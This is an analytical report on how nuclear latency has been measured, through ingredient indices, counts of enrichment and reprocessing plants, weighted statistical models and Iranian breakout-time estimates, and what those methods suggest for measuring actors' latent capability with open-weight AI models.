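# Measuring latent capability when AI model weights and training recipes spread

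## What nuclear latency is, and what it means for AI

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build one. The subject dates from the start of civilian nuclear power, because some of the plants that serve power reactors can also make the explosive core of a bomb. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, asked how quickly a government could build a nuclear weapon if it chose to, starting from the expertise and equipment it has today. The answer affects, for instance, how useful the ninety days' notice for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty is as a warning, and how stable a disarmed world would be if its members could rearm in five days rather than five years.

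A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence. Anyone with an internet connection can download capable AI models, alter them and run them on rented machines. What a person, company or government has done with such models so far is a poor guide to what that actor could do. Latent capability is the general term for something an actor could produce from what it holds or can obtain, but has not yet produced. Nuclear latency is one case, which researchers have been trying to measure since the 1970s.

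### Why the material matters most

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction of splitting atoms. Bomb-makers use either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to get.

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form useful in weapons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so engineers have to separate them by a difference in weight of about one percent. In this process, called enrichment, they usually turn the uranium into a gas and spin it repeatedly in high-speed centrifuges, which gradually raises the share of uranium-235. Reactor fuel typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons material about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), and centrifuges can make both. Plutonium barely exists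 in nature. It forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a separate plant must then extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel, a process called reprocessing.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) ranks collecting enough fissile material as the most difficult step for a would-be nuclear state. It adds that enrichment and reprocessing are both part of a peaceful fuel cycle, so neither proves that a state intends to build a bomb. Sagan goes further and treats the ability to produce fissile material as the test of nuclear latency, because a state that can neither enrich uranium nor make and separate plutonium cannot build its own weapon, even if it has many physicists.

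Fissile material is usually the bottleneck, meaning the required input or step that sets the total time. Once a state has the material, designing and building the weapon may take longest. Breakout time, the figure that dominates public argument about Iran, covers only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, not the time needed to build the bomb.

People easily overlook the need for fissile material. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told its General Conference that by some estimates forty or more countries had the know-how to build nuclear weapons if they had the fissile material. As Sagan recounts, Greenpeace announced a year later that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months. It left out the condition, even though obtaining fissile material is most of the difficulty.

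### Self-sufficiency, latency and a confusing word

Sagan attributes much of this muddle to scholars measuring self-sufficiency and calling it latency. Self-sufficiency is the ability to reach a capability eventually without outside help, while latency is how quickly a state could get there from where it stands. The political scientist Richard Stoll, whose figures Sagan criticises, had credited a country with latent capacity when its own technical, industrial and financial resources could support an entirely home-grown weapons programme, which is a test of self-sufficiency. A rich industrial country with no enrichment plant might pass that test and still be many years from a bomb, while a poorer country might fail it but be close because it had bought or stolen what it could not make.

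The historical record supports Sagan. Every nuclear state had some outside help, so a measure that assumes a state works alone doesn't match how any of them developed nuclear weapons. The first two, the United States and the Soviet Union, drew variously on German scientists, scientists from allied countries and spies in other states' programmes. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, adds later cases, including Soviet help to China in the 1950s, Chinese help to Pakistan, and the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan passed know-how to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

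Some authors use "latency" for a status and others for a length of time. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, which summarizes a 2014 specialist workshop in Washington, treats it as the possession of many or all of the technologies, materials and expertise that a weapon requires, short of a finished weapon. (The participants could not agree on whether a precise definition was even desirable.) *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a study from Texas A&M University, defines it as the expected time a state would take to develop a deliverable weapon. The study therefore finds that a commercial enrichment plant would *reduce* South Korea's latency, because the plant would bring the country nearer to a bomb. Ford, speaking of Japan, describes the same movement toward a bomb as "more" latency. Sagan defines latency by speed, yet writes of a "high degree" of it when he means that a state is close to a bomb.

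To avoid confusing the two senses, this report uses "nuclear latency" from here on only for the ability, and does not describe it as going up or down. The quantity to measure is the time to capability, meaning how long an actor would need, after deciding to go ahead, to have a stated capability in usable form. A shorter time always means the actor is closer to that capability.

The word "stated" matters in that definition because the time needed depends on what is being built. Outside observers often say that Japan could have nuclear weapons within six months to a year. Sagan reports that an internal Japanese government study estimated three to five years. Both estimates could be right, because the study covered a programme that included a breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough to fit on a missile.

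### What goes into an AI capability

At first sight, the AI counterpart to a stock of nuclear material is a file containing a model's weights. Chatham House describes weights as the learned parameters that determine a model's behaviour. They are a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send in requests. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* describes one such model, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, as free to download and adaptable to any language. In April 2026 it briefly led the open-weight models on a widely watched index. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones. The release lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight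 model that performs about as well.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. This takes far less work than training a model from scratch. Ukraine built its national language model this way, starting from Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. The reasoning, as given in a Tony Blair Institute report, was that the part a country needs to own is the adaptation layer.

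To make the next model, someone who has a model's weights also needs the training recipe and people who can follow it. The recipe is the data choices, methods, settings and order of steps developers use to train a model. Some of the skill needed to follow it is tacit knowledge, which comes with practice and which written instructions do not fully convey, such as a sense of when a training run is going wrong and what to try next. Pilat also counts tacit knowledge among the nuclear ingredients.

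The last requirement is computing power, and training a model takes far more of it than answering a single request. Training a large model from scratch requires many specialised chips working together for a long time. Running a finished model takes much less per request, but the total grows with the number of requests and of copies running. An actor may therefore have enough computing power to run a model but far too little to train one. It may also depend on someone else for either. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that this leaves the project exposed to American jurisdiction.

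The nuclear comparison is imperfect because model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied at almost no cost. Nuclear analysts could identify the scarce material and ask how fast a state might make more of it. In AI, the weights look most valuable but may be the least scarce item, and the bottleneck may be chips, skill, or something unrelated to computers. The bottleneck probably differs from one actor to the next.

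### A model's ability and an actor's

"Latent capability" can therefore refer to two easily confused things in AI. A model's latent capability is what it could do with good instructions, suitable tools, fine-tuning and many attempts, which may be more than ordinary use shows. An actor's latent capability is what a particular person, company or state could achieve with that model, given their skill, data, money, computing power and equipment.

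Suppose a small country's health ministry downloads a model that a strong team could fine-tune to summarise patient records reliably in the national language. The ministry has the records and the chips but no engineers. The model's latent capability is high, while the ministry's time to capability is the time it takes to hire and settle a team, perhaps a year. Downloading a better model next month might not shorten that at all. Conversely, a practised group may combine several middling models with its own software and get better results than any test of a single model would have predicted.

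For harmful tasks, the gap between knowing how to do something and being able to do it is crucial. A model that could explain every step of a dangerous process would still not supply the materials, laboratory or hands-on skill, much as ElBaradei's forty countries had the know-how but mostly lacked fissile material. Researchers study this gap by measuring uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves a person's or group's performance at a harmful task. Marginal uplift is a stricter measure that counts only the improvement over what they could do with the tools they would otherwise have, including AI models already released.

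The actor need not be a state, either. Participants in Pilat's workshop discussed whether companies and other non-state groups could have latent nuclear capability, but reached no consensus. There is less reason for doubt with AI, since a company or a handful of people can download the same weights as a government.

### "AI latency" for Europe

*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) explicitly applies the idea of nuclear latency to AI and treats it as a goal. Ward-Jackson and McBride argue that Europe cannot afford to match the leading American and Chinese developers, citing an estimate that an independent European digital stack would take $300 billion and a decade. But if Europe simply buys the best foreign AI, it has nothing to fall back on when a supplier or a foreign government cuts it off. Their model is Japan, which built a large civilian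 nuclear industry and accumulated separated plutonium while remaining without weapons. They argue that Europe should likewise keep the ability to produce a "good enough" AI model quickly in a crisis. In this report's terms, that model would be an adequate substitute, meaning another model or tool good enough for the capability in question.

They would begin with a coalition of willing countries, each of which must already have a national laboratory, a strong AI company or some equivalent. The plan then has five elements:

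1. A flagship programme, in a permanent institution, to fine-tune and repeatedly adapt leading open-weight models and to distil them, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme is the example to copy.
2. Investment in strategic datasets and shared computing power on European soil.
3. A pool of talent that covers every stage, from preparing data to deployment and safety, so that the knowledge does not sit only with foreign vendors.
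4. Open-source capability inside governments, including purchasing commitments and regular practice at switching from one model provider to another.
5. An agreed trigger for the emergency effort. They want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the alliance's mutual-defence clause, because a coalition that has to argue over what counts as a crisis will be paralysed when one comes.

In terms of Sagan's distinction, this is a plan for latency without self-sufficiency. It would rely heavily on open weights from American and Chinese companies, which seems a sensible trade-off, since no nuclear state was self-sufficient either. But the plan includes no numerical timeframe. Ward-Jackson and McBride use "rapidly" and "quickly" for two quite different tasks: putting an existing open-weight model into service, and building a new general-purpose model from scratch. A government office that has rehearsed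 the switch might manage the first in days, but the second requires a full training run and all the work leading up to it.

A real cut-off followed within five weeks of their article. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, while its other models stayed available. The government lifted the order on June 30. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch".

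The episode was a sudden export restriction, one of the triggers that Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest, and it shows why the missing number matters. The interruption lasted eighteen days, so an emergency programme with a time to capability of three months would have delivered its model long after access returned. An open-weight model already installed as a fallback, as Brookings recommends, would have been ready in time, and Anthropic's older models were presumably an adequate substitute for many users. The US Commerce Secretary kept the option of reimposing the restrictions, and the next interruption could be longer.

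### The same ability in other hands

If Europe carried out the plan, it would have people practised at taking a leading open-weight model, changing how it behaves, and running it on machines that no outsider can switch off. These skills would protect a hospital system or a ministry against losing access to AI, but they would also let a criminal group avoid every control that the developer of a closed model can exercise, from watching for abuse to closing the account. Leicht expects foreign states, criminal networks and other attackers to obtain near-leading AI partly through open systems of this kind, alongside stolen models and broken safeguards. He concludes that the countries they target need strong AI for their own defence, which makes the risk from one actor's latent capability a reason to build up another's.

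Nuclear policymakers have faced this problem for a long time. Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026) describes countries that are considering their own plants to protect against supply shocks, although the same plants can put a country on the path to a weapon. Ford remarks that hardly anyone worries about Germany's part in the enrichment consortium Urenco. Iran's centrifuges cause more concern, and Ford thinks Japan's closeness to a bomb may even do some good if it makes China more cautious.

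Some governments have used the ambiguity to deter attack. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a book chapter by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, opens with Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general who warned in 1977 that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had no bomb, but it had reactors and a small reprocessing facility near Belgrade. Ward-Jackson and McBride hope for a similar but milder effect when they promise "deterrence" from AI latency, presumably because a supplier gains less by cutting off a customer who can replace the product.

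None of these differences would appear in a time to capability. Pilat's workshop recognised that intentions cannot be inferred from latency alone, and the same is true for AI. If a ministry and a gang had the same weights, chips and skills, and were working towards the same capability, their times to capability would be the same.

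## Scoring countries by the ingredients they hold

An obvious way to measure nuclear latency is to list what a bomb programme needs and check which countries have it. Meyer did this for a simple, low-technology programme in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984). He needed to know which countries could make nuclear weapons because he was asking whether a country that becomes able to make them must eventually do so.

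Some ingredients, such as uranium deposits and electricity supply, were easy to look up. But no yearbook lists how many people in a country could build the explosive parts of a bomb, so for ingredients like this Meyer used proxies, available statistics that he hoped would track the missing ones. According to Sagan, Meyer assumed that a country had enough nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor (a small reactor for experiments and training) for three years. He assumed it had enough explosives and electronics specialists if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled cars and also made radios and television sets. Using ten indicators, Meyer found that 34 states could have built nuclear weapons in 1982.

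Richard Stoll updated Meyer's data in the 1990s and counted 48 capable states in 1992. The count rose partly because Stoll dropped Meyer's requirement that a country have its own uranium deposits, and assumed instead that every country had been able to get uranium since 1970. That assumption is somewhat reasonable, since countries do trade uranium. But natural uranium has to be processed into weapons material, and neither man checked whether a country had a plant that could do this.

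These counts affected arguments about whether the spread of nuclear weapons could be controlled. Stoll concluded that once a state had latent capacity, keeping it from getting nuclear weapons would be very difficult, perhaps impossible. The political scientist Jacques Hymans relied on Stoll's figures when he argued that controls on the supply of nuclear technology were becoming less useful. Sagan replies that the figures exaggerate how many states are close to a bomb, so they cannot show that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has failed.

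### The seven-part score

Jo and Gartzke (2007) shortened the list to seven indicators and gave a country one point for each one it met. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006), a companion document, gives the details. They dropped three of Meyer's indicators, including cement production and the size of the mining workforce, because nearly every country would pass. They also restored a uranium test, which a country could meet with known deposits or with uranium it had already produced. The scores cover 192 countries through 2002.

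Every indicator is a yes or a no. Jo and Gartzke accepted that quantities may matter, but they saw no clear way to decide how much steel or acid is enough. They also had to decide how to score a country that stops making something. In one version of the score, they assumed the country keeps the technology, and in another they took the point away.

The new score correlates with Meyer's at 0.987 and with Stoll's at 0.910, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is only weak evidence that the new score is accurate, because all three scores use much the same indicators. High correlations are therefore expected, and the scores could easily share errors.

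The table shows how three countries did on the seven indicators in 2001. The yes and no entries follow from Sagan's account of what each country lacked in the data.

| What a bomb programme needs | Statistic used as evidence | Trinidad and Tobago | North Korea | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Known deposits, or uranium already produced | No | Yes | Yes |
| Metallurgists | Steel or aluminium production | Yes | Yes | Yes |
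| Chemical engineers | Nitric or sulphuric acid production | Yes | No | No |
| Materials for explosives | Non-organic fertiliser production | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear engineers | Three years of running a reactor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explosives and electronics specialists | Making or assembling vehicles, and making radios or televisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Electricity | 200 megawatts of capacity, or a similar supply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
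| **Score out of 7** | | **5** | **4** | **5** |

Trinidad and Tobago, with no uranium and no reactor, therefore ranks above North Korea. North Korea had already separated plutonium from the fuel of its Yongbyon reactor, and it tested its first nuclear weapon five years later. Trinidad and Tobago also ties with South Africa, which had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them, and still held between 450 and 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

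The ranking is also unreliable at the top. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the maximum score in 2001, although none of them could make fissile material. Egypt, with only two research reactors, ranked above South Africa. Jo and Gartzke explain in their notes that Egypt did not realize its nuclear ambitions of the 1950s and 1960s because it failed to acquire the large reactors it needed to produce plutonium, but their score does not account for this obstacle.

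### Why adding up goes wrong

Part of the trouble is that none of the seven indicators measures the ability to make fissile material. The other part is that the score adds the indicators together, with one point for each, so a fertiliser plant makes up for a missing reactor. No quantity of fertiliser, steel or electricity can replace the core of a bomb, though some ingredients can substitute for others. For example, a country short of metallurgists may be able to hire foreign ones with its oil money.

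This example compares two invented countries on five inputs: fissile material, engineers, explosives, steel and electricity. Country A has everything except fissile material. Country B has fissile material, engineers and explosives, but it imports its steel and has a poor electricity supply.

- Adding the points gives A four out of five and B three, so A looks closer to a bomb.
- Now suppose that only fissile material, engineers and explosives are strictly necessary, and multiply those three scores instead of adding all five. A gets 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 and B gets 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

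A could double its steel output and train another thousand engineers, and its result would still be zero.

The same idea works when inputs come in degrees. A country's overall score is its lowest score across the necessary inputs. If it scores 0.9 for engineers, 0.8 for explosives and 0.1 for fissile material, its overall score is 0.1, and only more fissile material will raise it. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are real alternatives, so the score for fissile material should be the higher of the country's scores for those two. Converting a low score into months or years needs a different kind of estimate.

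A sum can let a country pass without something essential, but a strict rule can also err, by failing a country for lacking something it doesn't need, if the list of necessary inputs is wrong or relies on poor proxies. Stoll described each of his ten criteria as a necessary condition for producing nuclear weapons. North Korea failed three of them in 1992: nitric acid production, chemical engineers, and the specialists whose presence he inferred from the car and radio industries. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that North Korea had removed fuel rods containing plutonium from its reactor in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Evidently a country can do without a car industry, or at least without one that appears in the statistics.

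Sagan found an even weaker proxy in the same article. Jo and Gartzke had no direct measure of whether knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons had spread, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. In any given year, that number rises by the same amount for every country, whatever anyone there has learned. They used it to suggest that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might have sped up the spread of nuclear knowledge, but a measure of elapsed time can't support that conclusion.

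### Counting plants instead

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, followed Sagan's advice and counted the facilities that make fissile material. Their dataset lists individual enrichment and reprocessing plants rather than countries, and covers 241 plants in 31 countries from 1939 to 2012. Only 10 of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons, so ability alone is a poor guide to intent.

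To find the plants, they first narrowed the search to the 69 countries that had operated at least one research reactor, reasoning that a state without one was very unlikely to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They then searched trade journals, agency records and other open sources one country at a time. They included a plant in the dataset only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and most had five or more. To rule a country out, they wanted at least five sources indicating that it had never pursued such a plant. They excluded 38 of the 69 countries this way.

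The dataset counts any plant on which construction began, even if it never worked, though most were finished. It counts two technologies on one site as two plants, as at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium by both diffusion and electromagnetic separation. A plant that moves also counts twice. For each plant, the dataset records the years of construction and operation, the technology, any military role, any international inspection, and whether the builders had foreign help or began in secret. Of the 31 countries, 27 built at least one plant with foreign help.

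The plants also differ greatly in size. About 40 percent are laboratory facilities, which typically show that a technique works. Another 30 percent are pilot plants, the usual step before large-scale production, and the remaining 30 percent are commercial. A country with one laboratory is not in the same position as Japan, and Fuhrmann and Tkach suggest that researchers who doubt whether Yugoslavia belongs on the list can leave out every country that had only laboratories. But Israel and North Korea both made enough material for bombs without a commercial plant, and when Italy sold Iraq a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility in the late 1970s, American officials worried that it would let Saddam Hussein make nuclear weapons.

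The count depends heavily on the criterion. Fuhrmann and Tkach cite one author who uses having a civil nuclear programme as the test, which could admit as many as 69 countries. Two researchers who looked for large-scale production of nuclear fuel in states without weapons found only five: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. That test leaves out South Africa, which could make bomb material on a smaller scale.

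The results are fairly stable, though, when the criterion is having any enrichment or reprocessing plant. A public copy of the data, *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann 2016), lists 253 plants, twelve more than the article. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) counts only operational plants and finds that 32 states have had one at some time. The indicator lists were much more sensitive to assumptions, since Stoll's single assumption about uranium helped push the total from 34 to 48.

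The dataset's main weakness is that it can include secret plants only if someone later exposed them, and 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant covertly. Fuhrmann and Tkach think journalists have a fairly good record of finding hidden plants. They expect that any still missing are recent and belong to states already suspected of wanting them for military purposes, possibly including Iran. If so, the dataset is missing plants in the countries where an accurate count matters most. The figures are more reliable as history than as a list of who could build a bomb today.

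Fuhrmann and Tkach have used the dataset to test a claim about deterrence. They looked at disputes between 1945 and 2000 and found that a state without nuclear weapons was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a military dispute in a given year if it had an enrichment or reprocessing facility. They call the evidence preliminary, and it is a correlation. Their analysis also treats a laboratory as equal to an industrial plant, so it can't show whether being closer to a bomb deters more.

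### Weighting the evidence

Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, went back to using many indicators but stopped treating them as equal. They criticized the older scores for adding up points as if every indicator were equally informative and free of errors. They instead used item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner has to infer a pupil's ability from the answers, and some questions separate strong pupils from weak ones much better than others. In the nuclear version, the pupils are countries and the questions are activities such as running a power plant.

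The standard formula for yes-or-no questions is the two-parameter logistic model. It gives the probability P that a country shows a particular indicator:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the country's unobserved nuclear proficiency. Each indicator has a difficulty, b, which is the proficiency at which a country has an even chance of showing that indicator. Each indicator also has an informativeness, a, which sets how sharply the probability rises as proficiency passes b.

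To illustrate the effect of a, suppose two indicators have the same difficulty, b = 1, but different values of a, and compare a weak country at θ = 0 with a strong one at θ = 2. If a is 3, the weak country has about a 5 percent chance of showing the indicator and the strong one about 95 percent. Seeing the indicator in a country we know nothing else about therefore multiplies the odds that it is strong rather than weak by about 20. If a is 0.3, the chances are about 43 and 57 percent, and the same observation multiplies the odds by only 1.35. A simple sum would add one point in both cases.

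Researchers estimate a, b and θ from the pattern of yeses and noes across all the countries. *Variable Selection in Latent Regression IRT Models via Knockoffs* (2022) describes a similar method that the OECD uses for PISA, its international tests of school pupils. The OECD first estimates the properties of each question from the answers in all countries, then treats those properties as known when it estimates the pupils' proficiency.

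Martinec reports, in slides also titled *Almost Nuclear*, that exploring a weapons programme, having power plants, and reprocessing were noisy indicators in Smith and Spaniel's analysis. Reprocessing is a surprise, because it is one of the two routes to fissile material. It is probably noisy because a country taking the uranium route does not need it, so its absence reveals little. Some countries also reprocess fuel for civilian reasons.

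Smith and Spaniel's Bayesian method gives a best estimate of each country's proficiency and a range of plausible values. If the ranges for two countries overlap heavily, the data do not show which is more proficient, even if a simple score puts one a point ahead. Other researchers can also account for this uncertainty in their own work. For instance, researchers studying whether proficient states fight fewer wars can check whether their result holds when the proficiency figures vary within their ranges. Smith and Spaniel demonstrate this kind of check by re-examining earlier findings. But the ranges reflect only the uncertainty that the statistical model includes, so they don't account for a secret plant that is missing from the data.

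Even with better weights, a country that lacks something indispensable can still make up the loss elsewhere, although it now needs informative indicators to do so. This is because the two-parameter formula estimates a country's θ from the indicators only through a weighted sum of its yeses, with the values of a as the weights. Martinec adds that the method does not explicitly model change over time or the dependence of one activity on another. Dependence matters because a reprocessing plant is of little use to a country with no spent fuel. Smith and Spaniel report that their estimates fit the known patterns, so gross errors like the one over Trinidad and Tobago may be rare in practice, but the formula does not rule them out.

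### Weak proxies for AI

Similar statistics are already collected for AI, which makes them tempting to use. The closest equivalent to Meyer's car factories is the number of software engineers in a country. This number is somewhat related to the skill that matters, but most software engineers have never trained a large model, and those who have may work for a foreign company. It also doesn't show how few people a project might need. If one practised team of six can fine-tune a model for the task in question, a small country with that team is better placed than a large one without it.

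Download counts can overstate or understate how many groups are able to use a model. Automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, and many people who download a model never run it. But one download can also supply a whole organisation, or anyone its members share the file with.

Stoll's assumption about uranium is nearly true of published weights. Weights may still be necessary, but an ingredient that everyone has can't be used to distinguish between actors. In the item response formula, it would be a question so easy that every pupil answers it correctly. The time since a model's release also doesn't show how widely the skill to use it has spread, just as the number of years since 1938 didn't show how widely the skill to build a bomb had spread.

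Chips look more promising because they are physical, expensive and in limited supply. But a count of the chips an actor owns omits those it could rent. It also doesn't show whether the chips are linked closely enough to train a large model together, whether they are already in use for other work, or whether a foreign government could interfere with their use. The number of chips needed also depends on whether the actor wants to train a model or only run one.

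Adding all these figures into an index would again hide missing inputs. The health ministry in the earlier example would score three out of four, for its weights, records and chips, and look nearly ready despite having no engineers. For a harmful capability, the index may not include the missing input, such as a laboratory.

Judging by the nuclear work, it is better to look for direct evidence of the hardest step, as Fuhrmann and Tkach did with enrichment plants. For AI, this might be a record that a group has already fine-tuned a model of a given size for a comparable task, and that the result worked. Companies and governments sometimes publish such work, but a criminal group would not, and it would have no large building for a journalist to find. Requiring two independent sources was reasonable for an enrichment plant, but there may not be even one for a fine-tuning run on a few rented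 machines.

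## Estimating the time to a first weapon

Lists of ingredients and plants show which countries might be able to make a bomb, but not how long any of them would need. The best-known attempt to supply a number is breakout time, which covers only the weapons-grade material for one bomb. For uranium it comes from a single division:

breakout time = enrichment work needed ÷ enrichment work done per year

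Engineers use separative work units to measure the effort of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. The work needed depends on how much weapons-grade uranium a state wants and how enriched its starting material is. The work done per year is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the annual output of each.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), worked through the Iranian case in 2015 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Turning natural uranium into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,000 units. Iran then had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its oldest model, each capable of about one unit a year:

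5,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

Iran had almost as many centrifuges idle as running, and switching on the idle ones would have shortened the time to about three months. A deal that left it with 6,500 centrifuges would have lengthened it to about nine months.

The estimate is only as reliable as its inputs. Heinonen assumed that each machine produced 1 unit a year, the top of the 0.75 to 1 range that Iran's machines had averaged. At 0.75, the same 9,000 machines would need nearly nine months. The IAEA's convention for one bomb's worth is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but a real weapon might need less.

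### Work already done

A state that starts with partly enriched uranium can reach weapons grade much sooner, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 3.67 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, cuts that to about 26, and enrichment to 20 percent cuts it to four.

According to a later paper by Simon Henderson for the Washington Institute, making one kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 170 units of enrichment work from natural uranium, 63 from reactor fuel enriched to 3.67 percent, and 18 from uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. By these figures, more than 60 percent of the work is done once uranium reaches the reactor fuel level, and about 90 percent is done once it nears 20 percent.

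The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, quoted by the American think tank FPRI, call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". Breakout time includes only the enrichment work that remains. In Heinonen's example, starting from Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent cuts the time from over six months to three, without adding centrifuges.

Iran later went much further and enriched uranium to 60 percent. It held 440.9 kilograms of this material just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Goldston, in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), calculates that Iran had done about 55,330 units of work on the stock, about 99 percent of the total, and needed only 564 more to bring all of it to 90 percent. A single group of 175 newer centrifuges, doing 912 units a year, could do the remaining work in about 226 days. By the IAEA's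 convention, the 90 percent uranium would be enough for nine bombs, or one every 25 days.

A limit on centrifuges alone would therefore achieve little, and the 2015 nuclear agreement also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, and the combined limits held its breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week".

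Stock limits have their own weakness, because a state that must keep exporting or converting uranium to stay under the limit can stop, and blame a broken plant or a late shipment while its stock grows. FPRI argues that a low limit on centrifuges is safer in this respect, since a state would have to install more machines to shorten its breakout time.

Published model weights, like enriched uranium, are stored work. Iran had to do its own enrichment, but anyone who downloads the weights starts close to the end of the process, because the developer has already paid for the expensive training.

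### Estimates since the strikes

The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the Iranian enrichment plants known to be working, and a second US and Israeli campaign began in February 2026. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, so outsiders do not know how much of its uranium enriched to 60 percent Iran can still reach, or how many centrifuges it has. Both figures are inputs to the breakout formula.

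Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes, responded by calculating times for a range of scenarios. The table shows its minimum times for enriching enough uranium for five bombs at a secret site.

| Starting material | About 1,000 centrifuges | About 1,600 centrifuges | About 3,100 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent uranium | 45 days | 29 days | 15 days |
| 5 percent uranium | 473 days | 305 days | 153 days |
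| Natural uranium | 1,535 days | 992 days | 496 days |

The times run from two weeks to more than four years. Tripling the number of centrifuges cuts the time to a third, but starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent instead of natural uranium cuts it to less than a thirtieth. The figures assume that Iran has already built the site and installed newer centrifuges there, and they exclude the work of turning the material into weapons.

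The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* (2025) includes a similar worst case. If Iran had already moved uranium and advanced centrifuges to a small hidden site, its breakout time could be only weeks.

Before the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a complete weapon in three to six months, and afterwards they estimated about nine months to a year, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Two months of renewed war had not changed the later estimate. American attacks in 2026 had mostly targeted conventional forces, and Iran was thought to still have its uranium. James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, two arms control experts cited in CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, also thought that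 Iran could build a weapon in a year.

Some officials gave much longer estimates, partly because they weren't estimating the time to a weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Iran would need "years" to rebuild its three main sites. The Arms Control Association replies that Iran could return to the threshold of a weapon without rebuilding all three. It also criticizes officials for never making clear what they were measuring the setback against.

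Analysts also disagree about how much the loss of skilled people matters. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, which concluded that the strikes had dealt a major setback to Iran's ability to develop weapons by killing key personnel as well as wrecking facilities. The institute's head, David Albright, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". If he is right, Iran may now be limited by tacit knowledge rather than uranium, and an estimate based on its uranium stockpile would make it look closer to a bomb than it is.

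The uncertainty had not shrunk by November 2026. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant the day before the 2025 bombing began, and inspectors have never seen it.

### What breakout time leaves out

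The most obvious step that breakout time omits is building the bomb itself. In 2015 US intelligence agencies thought that Iran would need a year for all the steps other than producing the material. Producing the material would also take a year, but Iran could work on both at once, so the total was about one year. By 2022 breakout time had fallen to as little as a week, but a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the other steps would still take about a year. The total time to a weapon had barely changed because enrichment was no longer the bottleneck.

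Estimates for those other steps are much less certain than the enrichment figures. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said an actual weapon would take "several months" but did not explain his assumptions. Confusing the time needed to enrich enough uranium with the time needed to build a weapon makes a country look far more dangerous than it is. Jeffrey Lewis told Scientific American there had been no evidence that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon, despite its large stock of 60 percent uranium.

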